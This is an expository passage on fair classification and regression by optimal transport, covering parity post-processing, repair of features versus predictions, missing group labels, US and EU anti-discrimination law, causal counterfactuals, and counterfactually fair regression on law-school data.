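*Fair and Optimal Classification via Post-Processing* (Xian, Yin and Zhao, 2022) determines the lowest error rate that parity allows for any number of groups and classes, which the exact result for numerical predictions does not cover. If a person's chance of repaying a loan is s, approving the loan is a mistake with probability 1 − s and refusing it is a mistake with probability s. If approval is coded as 1 and refusal as 0, the chance of a mistake is the distance from s to the decision. Minimizing errors is therefore a transport problem in which each group's scores move to 0 or 1, and parity requires the same share to reach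 1 in every group.

Among yes-or-no rules that approve the same share of each group, the most accurate one approves the people with the highest scores in each group. Setting the derivative of the error rate to zero shows that the groups' cutoffs, weighted by group size, must average 50%. For example, two equal groups might have cutoffs of 60% and 40%. Moving the scores to their barycenter and approving everyone above 50% gives the same decisions, so applying the result of Le Gouic and colleagues to a classifier's scores, as they suggest, is optimal here.

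In the loan example, the lowest error rate under parity is 15%, or 300 mistakes among 2,000 people. Any approval rate between 50% and 80%, if it is the same for both groups, gives this total, but the rate determines which group has more of the mistakes. Wrong scores add errors, but Xian and colleagues also show that parity still holds, provided the transport uses the scores' true distribution in each group.

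### Everyone needs a known Z

The map T(x, z) needs a new applicant's z as well as their features. In the earlier SAT example, a cutoff of 475 admits half of each sex after repair. If the college forgets to repair the new applicants' scores, the same cutoff admits 77% of women and 7% of men.

An applicant's stated sex, z, also changes their score. A raw score of 500 becomes 625 for a man and 437.5 for a woman, so some applicants may report z falsely when they report it themselves.

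Transforming the features and transforming the predictions both require z, but different people need it. When the features are repaired, an agency can hold z, apply the maps and pass on only X̃. Zehlike and colleagues likewise imagine an impartial party, private or public, that converts raw scores into fair ones before a bank sees them. Xu and Strohmer object to correcting predictions because z stays attached to each record until the last step, which raises the risk of a leak.

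Correcting predictions uses one-dimensional maps, which are easier to estimate, and the exact results on accuracy apply directly. It also works when a bank buys its scores from another company and can't see the model or its training data. It seems the better choice for an organization with one model and lawful access to z, while repaired features are more practical for an agency with many users.

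### Predictions when Z is missing

Generali Lince, Flamary and colleagues (2026) warn in *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression* that when a person's group is unknown, guessing it from the features and applying that group's map generally fails to achieve parity.

Suppose two equally large groups live in two equally large neighborhoods. Group A makes up 80% of the north, and group B makes up 80% of the south. In both groups, predictions are spread evenly from 55 to 65 in the north and from 45 to 55 in the south. If we guess that everyone in the north is in A and everyone in the south is in B, people in the north get ranks within A from 0.2 to 1, because the fifth of A that lives in the south has lower predictions. People in the south get ranks within B from 0 to 0.8. A lender who approves ranks above 0.8 would approve a quarter of the north and nobody in the south, which amounts to 20% of group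 A and 5% of group B.

Ranking people within their own neighborhood solves the problem without guessing anyone's group. If we match people of the same rank in the north and south and give them the average of their two predictions, predictions run from 50 to 60 in each neighborhood and are then independent of the group.

The general method works for two groups and starts from a measure of how much the features reveal:

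Δ(x) = P(Z = 1 | x)/λ₁ − P(Z = 0 | x)/λ₀,

where λ₁ and λ₀ are the groups' population shares. Δ is positive if x is more common in group 1, negative if it is more common in group 0, and zero if it is equally common in both. If A is group 1, Δ is 1.2 in the north and −1.2 in the south.

Parity holds exactly when the surplus of group 1 at points with positive Δ and the surplus of group 0 at points with negative Δ receive the same distribution of predictions. The method therefore matches points of the two kinds. If the best predictions without parity are h₁ and h₂, both points receive

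(|Δ₂| h₁ + |Δ₁| h₂) / (|Δ₁| + |Δ₂|).

The optimal matching minimizes the average of (h₁ − h₂)²/(|Δ₁| + |Δ₂|). People with Δ = 0 keep their original prediction.

Suppose a person with h₁ = 60 and Δ₁ = 0.3 is matched with one who has h₂ = 50 and Δ₂ = −1.2. Both get a prediction of 58. The first person's prediction changes by 2 and the second's by 8, because features that reveal less about the group need less correction.

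Divol and Gaucher found this solution for exact parity, and Generali Lince and colleagues extend it to partial parity. With a penalty on the squared W2 distance, the predictions for matched people move only part of the way toward each other. With a penalty on total variation, a matched pair either gets the same prediction or keeps both original ones. These two results resemble geometric and random repair, respectively.

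The method still needs training data that contain Z to estimate Δ, and errors in the estimate can leave some dependence on Z. It also corrects only one model's predictions, so an agency couldn't use it to publish a repaired table. And it can't be more accurate than the best method with access to Z, since a method with that access doesn't have to use Z.

### The law on treating groups differently

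US employers have used a version of the rank map. In the 1980s, the US Employment Service converted scores on its General Aptitude Test Battery into percentile ranks within racial and ethnic groups. Congress banned the practice in the Civil Rights Act of 1991, which forbids employers to adjust the scores of employment-related tests, use different cutoffs or otherwise alter the results on the basis of race, color, religion, sex or national origin (42 U.S.C. 2000e-2(l)).

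This provision prohibits applying a separate map to each sex's scores on a hiring test. It doesn't cover bail or lending, but federal rules also generally forbid US lenders to use race or sex when they judge an application.

Federal pressure to reduce disparate impact weakened in April 2025, when President Trump ordered agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact rules. The order could not repeal the employment statute, and workers can still sue under it.

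Zehlike and colleagues offer the most detailed legal defense of repair. They argue that courts in the US and the EU allow more correction of a selection procedure during its design than after candidates are scored. For the later stage, the EU's Court of Justice ruled out automatic and unconditional preference in *Kalanke* (1995) and required an assessment of the individual candidates in *Marschall* (1997). Zehlike and colleagues conclude that transport can satisfy these rulings if a human reviews the new ranking and can overrule it. They add that the method starts from each candidate's qualifications and imposes no fixed quota.

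The argument works better for training a model on repaired data than for repairing new applicants' scores. Parity requires repairing the new scores, which changes each applicant's score according to their group. Full repair with a common cutoff also makes the expected share admitted the same in every group, which is close to a quota in effect. The account of US law is out of date on admissions, because in 2023 the Supreme Court ruled against the race-conscious policies of Harvard and the University of North Carolina.

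In EU law, a neutral rule with unequal results can be lawful if it pursues a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. Zehlike and colleagues point out that a larger gap between groups is harder to justify, so even partial repair lowers the legal risk. They recommend full repair for insurers, who may not base prices on sex under the 2011 *Test-Achats* ruling. But the map gives different final scores to a man and a woman with the same raw risk score, so it also seems open to the objection that it bases prices on sex.

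EU data protection law gives special protection to data on ethnic origin, religion, health and some other attributes, but not to data on sex or age. The AI Act, in the version adopted in 2024, lets providers of high-risk AI systems use specially protected data when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias and other data, including synthetic or anonymized data, would not suffice. The provider must restrict and document access, may not pass the data to others, and must delete them once the bias is corrected or the retention period ends. An analyst who estimates the maps once can meet these conditions more easily than a provider whose system needs every new person's ethnic origin for as long as it runs.

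### Would the person really have had these values?

De Lara, González-Sanz and colleagues (2021), in *Transport-based Counterfactual Models*, estimated the optimal map from men to women using the heights and weights of 247 men and 260 women. The map matches a man of 190 cm and 80 kg to a woman of 177 cm and 59 kg. Repair to the barycenter of two equal groups would move him halfway, to 183.5 cm and 69.5 kg. A repaired record therefore averages a person's counterparts in the different groups, and these may not be the right counterparts.

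A structural causal model gives one definition of the right counterpart. Its equations compute each feature from Z, the other features and a noise term, which stands for everything else about the person. To find the counterpart, called a counterfactual, we keep the person's noise terms, change Z and compute the features again.

In a linear model, the equations are

X = MX + aZ + b + U,

where the matrix M describes how the features affect each other, the vector a gives the direct effects of Z, b is a constant vector, and U is the noise. Solving for X gives

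X = (I − M)⁻¹ (aZ + b + U).

Changing Z from z to z′ adds (I − M)⁻¹ a (z′ − z) to the features, the same shift for everyone. A shift is an optimal transport map, so the two approaches agree. *What is a good matching of probability measures?* (De Lara and Ganassali, 2025) proves this even for models in which features affect each other in a loop. The result applies to observed groups only if the noise is also independent of Z.

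De Lara and colleagues compared a linear causal model with a transport map on law students' entrance-exam scores and grades. The two methods gave similar counterparts for most students. The causal model produced some grade averages above the maximum of 4.0, because real grades don't follow the linear equations exactly. The transport map gave plausible values but matched some unusual students badly.

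Beyond linear models, agreement is rarer. For models without loops whose group distributions have densities, De Lara and Ganassali prove that the causal maps are optimal transport maps exactly when each feature's counterfactual value depends only on that feature's original value and never decreases with it. The earlier example with correlations of ±0.8 can violate this. Suppose Z has no effect on x₁, and

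x₂ = 0.8x₁ + 0.6u in group A,

x₂ = −0.8x₁ + 0.6u in group B.

A person in A with the values (1, 1) has u = 1/3. In B, the same person would have (1, −0.6). The optimal transport map instead sends this person to (0.33, 0.33), which changes x₁ even though Z doesn't affect it.

Johndrow and Lum's chain gives the correct answer here if it starts with x₁. More generally, De Lara and Ganassali show that such maps, applied in causal order, give the causal counterfactuals if each feature responds to its own noise in the same direction in every group. So the order of the features, which Johndrow and Lum chose for convenience, matters for anyone who interprets the repaired records causally.

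We can't tell from the data alone which reading is right. Let U be standard normal, and compare a model in which X = U in both groups with one in which X = U in group A and X = −U in group B. X is standard normal in both groups under either model. But a person in A with the value 1 has a counterpart in B with the value 1 in the first model and −1 in the second.

With three or more groups, a further obstacle is that optimal maps between pairs of groups are often inconsistent. Causal counterfactuals are consistent, meaning that going from A to B and then to C gives the same result as going directly from A to C. For Gaussian distributions centered at zero, each optimal map is a symmetric matrix. The product of two symmetric matrices is usually not symmetric, so composing two optimal maps usually doesn't give a third. Maps that pass through one common distribution, as in repair, are always consistent.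 De Lara and Ganassali leave open whether every consistent family of maps comes from a causal model.

### Parity among people of equal ability

Counterfactual fairness requires a person's prediction to keep the same distribution if Z changes and the person's underlying traits do not. Generali Lince, Gaucher and colleagues study this for a hidden trait V, such as a student's ability, in *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport* (2026). They assume that V is independent of Z and that the analyst can recover it from X and Z. The features depend on V, Z and noise, and the counterfactual uses a fresh draw of the noise.

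Under these assumptions, they prove that counterfactual fairness is the same as parity among people with equal V. The best fair prediction again comes from matching ranks, but each student is now ranked only against students of the same group and ability. The prediction is the weighted mean of the groups' predictions at that rank and ability.

Because V is independent of Z, parity at every level of V implies overall parity, but the reverse is false. In the paper's simulation, ability V is uniform between 0 and 1. The feature is V plus noise in one group and −V plus noise in the other, and the label is almost equal to the feature. Matching ranks overall therefore pairs the most able people in one group with the least able in the other. The typical error is about 0.50 with overall parity, 0.58 with parity at each level of V, and 0.65 for a prediction that uses V alone. However, overall parity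 leaves a quarter of the original inequality between people of equal ability.

Because ability is continuous, the method divides it into intervals, as it does with a continuous Z. The remaining inequality, measured by squared W2 distance, falls as n^(−1/3), up to a logarithmic factor, where n is the number of records. Halving it therefore takes about eight times as many records. Generali Lince and colleagues prove that no method can estimate the best fair prediction at a faster rate in the worst case.

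The method was tested on first-year grades of Black and white law students. Ability was estimated separately with a causal model and with a variational autoencoder, a type of neural network. The table gives each result as a multiple of the uncorrected model's result.

| Estimate of ability | Method | Typical error | Inequality at equal ability | Overall inequality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal model | Ability alone | 1.086 | 0.0015 | 0.0015 |
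| | Overall parity | 1.052 | 0.088 | 0.0046 |
| | Parity at equal ability | 1.054 | 0.0091 | 0.0015 |
| Neural network | Ability alone | 1.003 | 0.40 | 0.69 |
| | Overall parity | 1.024 | 16.6 | 0.0068 |
| | Parity at equal ability | 1.002 | 0.20 | 0.77 |

With the causal model's estimate of ability, enforcing parity at equal ability caused almost no more loss than enforcing overall parity, and it left about a tenth as much inequality between equally able students as overall parity did. With the neural network's estimate, parity at equal ability left 77% of the overall inequality, while enforcing overall parity made the inequality at equal ability almost 17 times as large. Both results suggest that the network's estimate depended on race, contrary to the method's assumption. An analyst who used this estimate would treat most of the difference between Black and white students as a difference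 in ability, including any part that came from discrimination.
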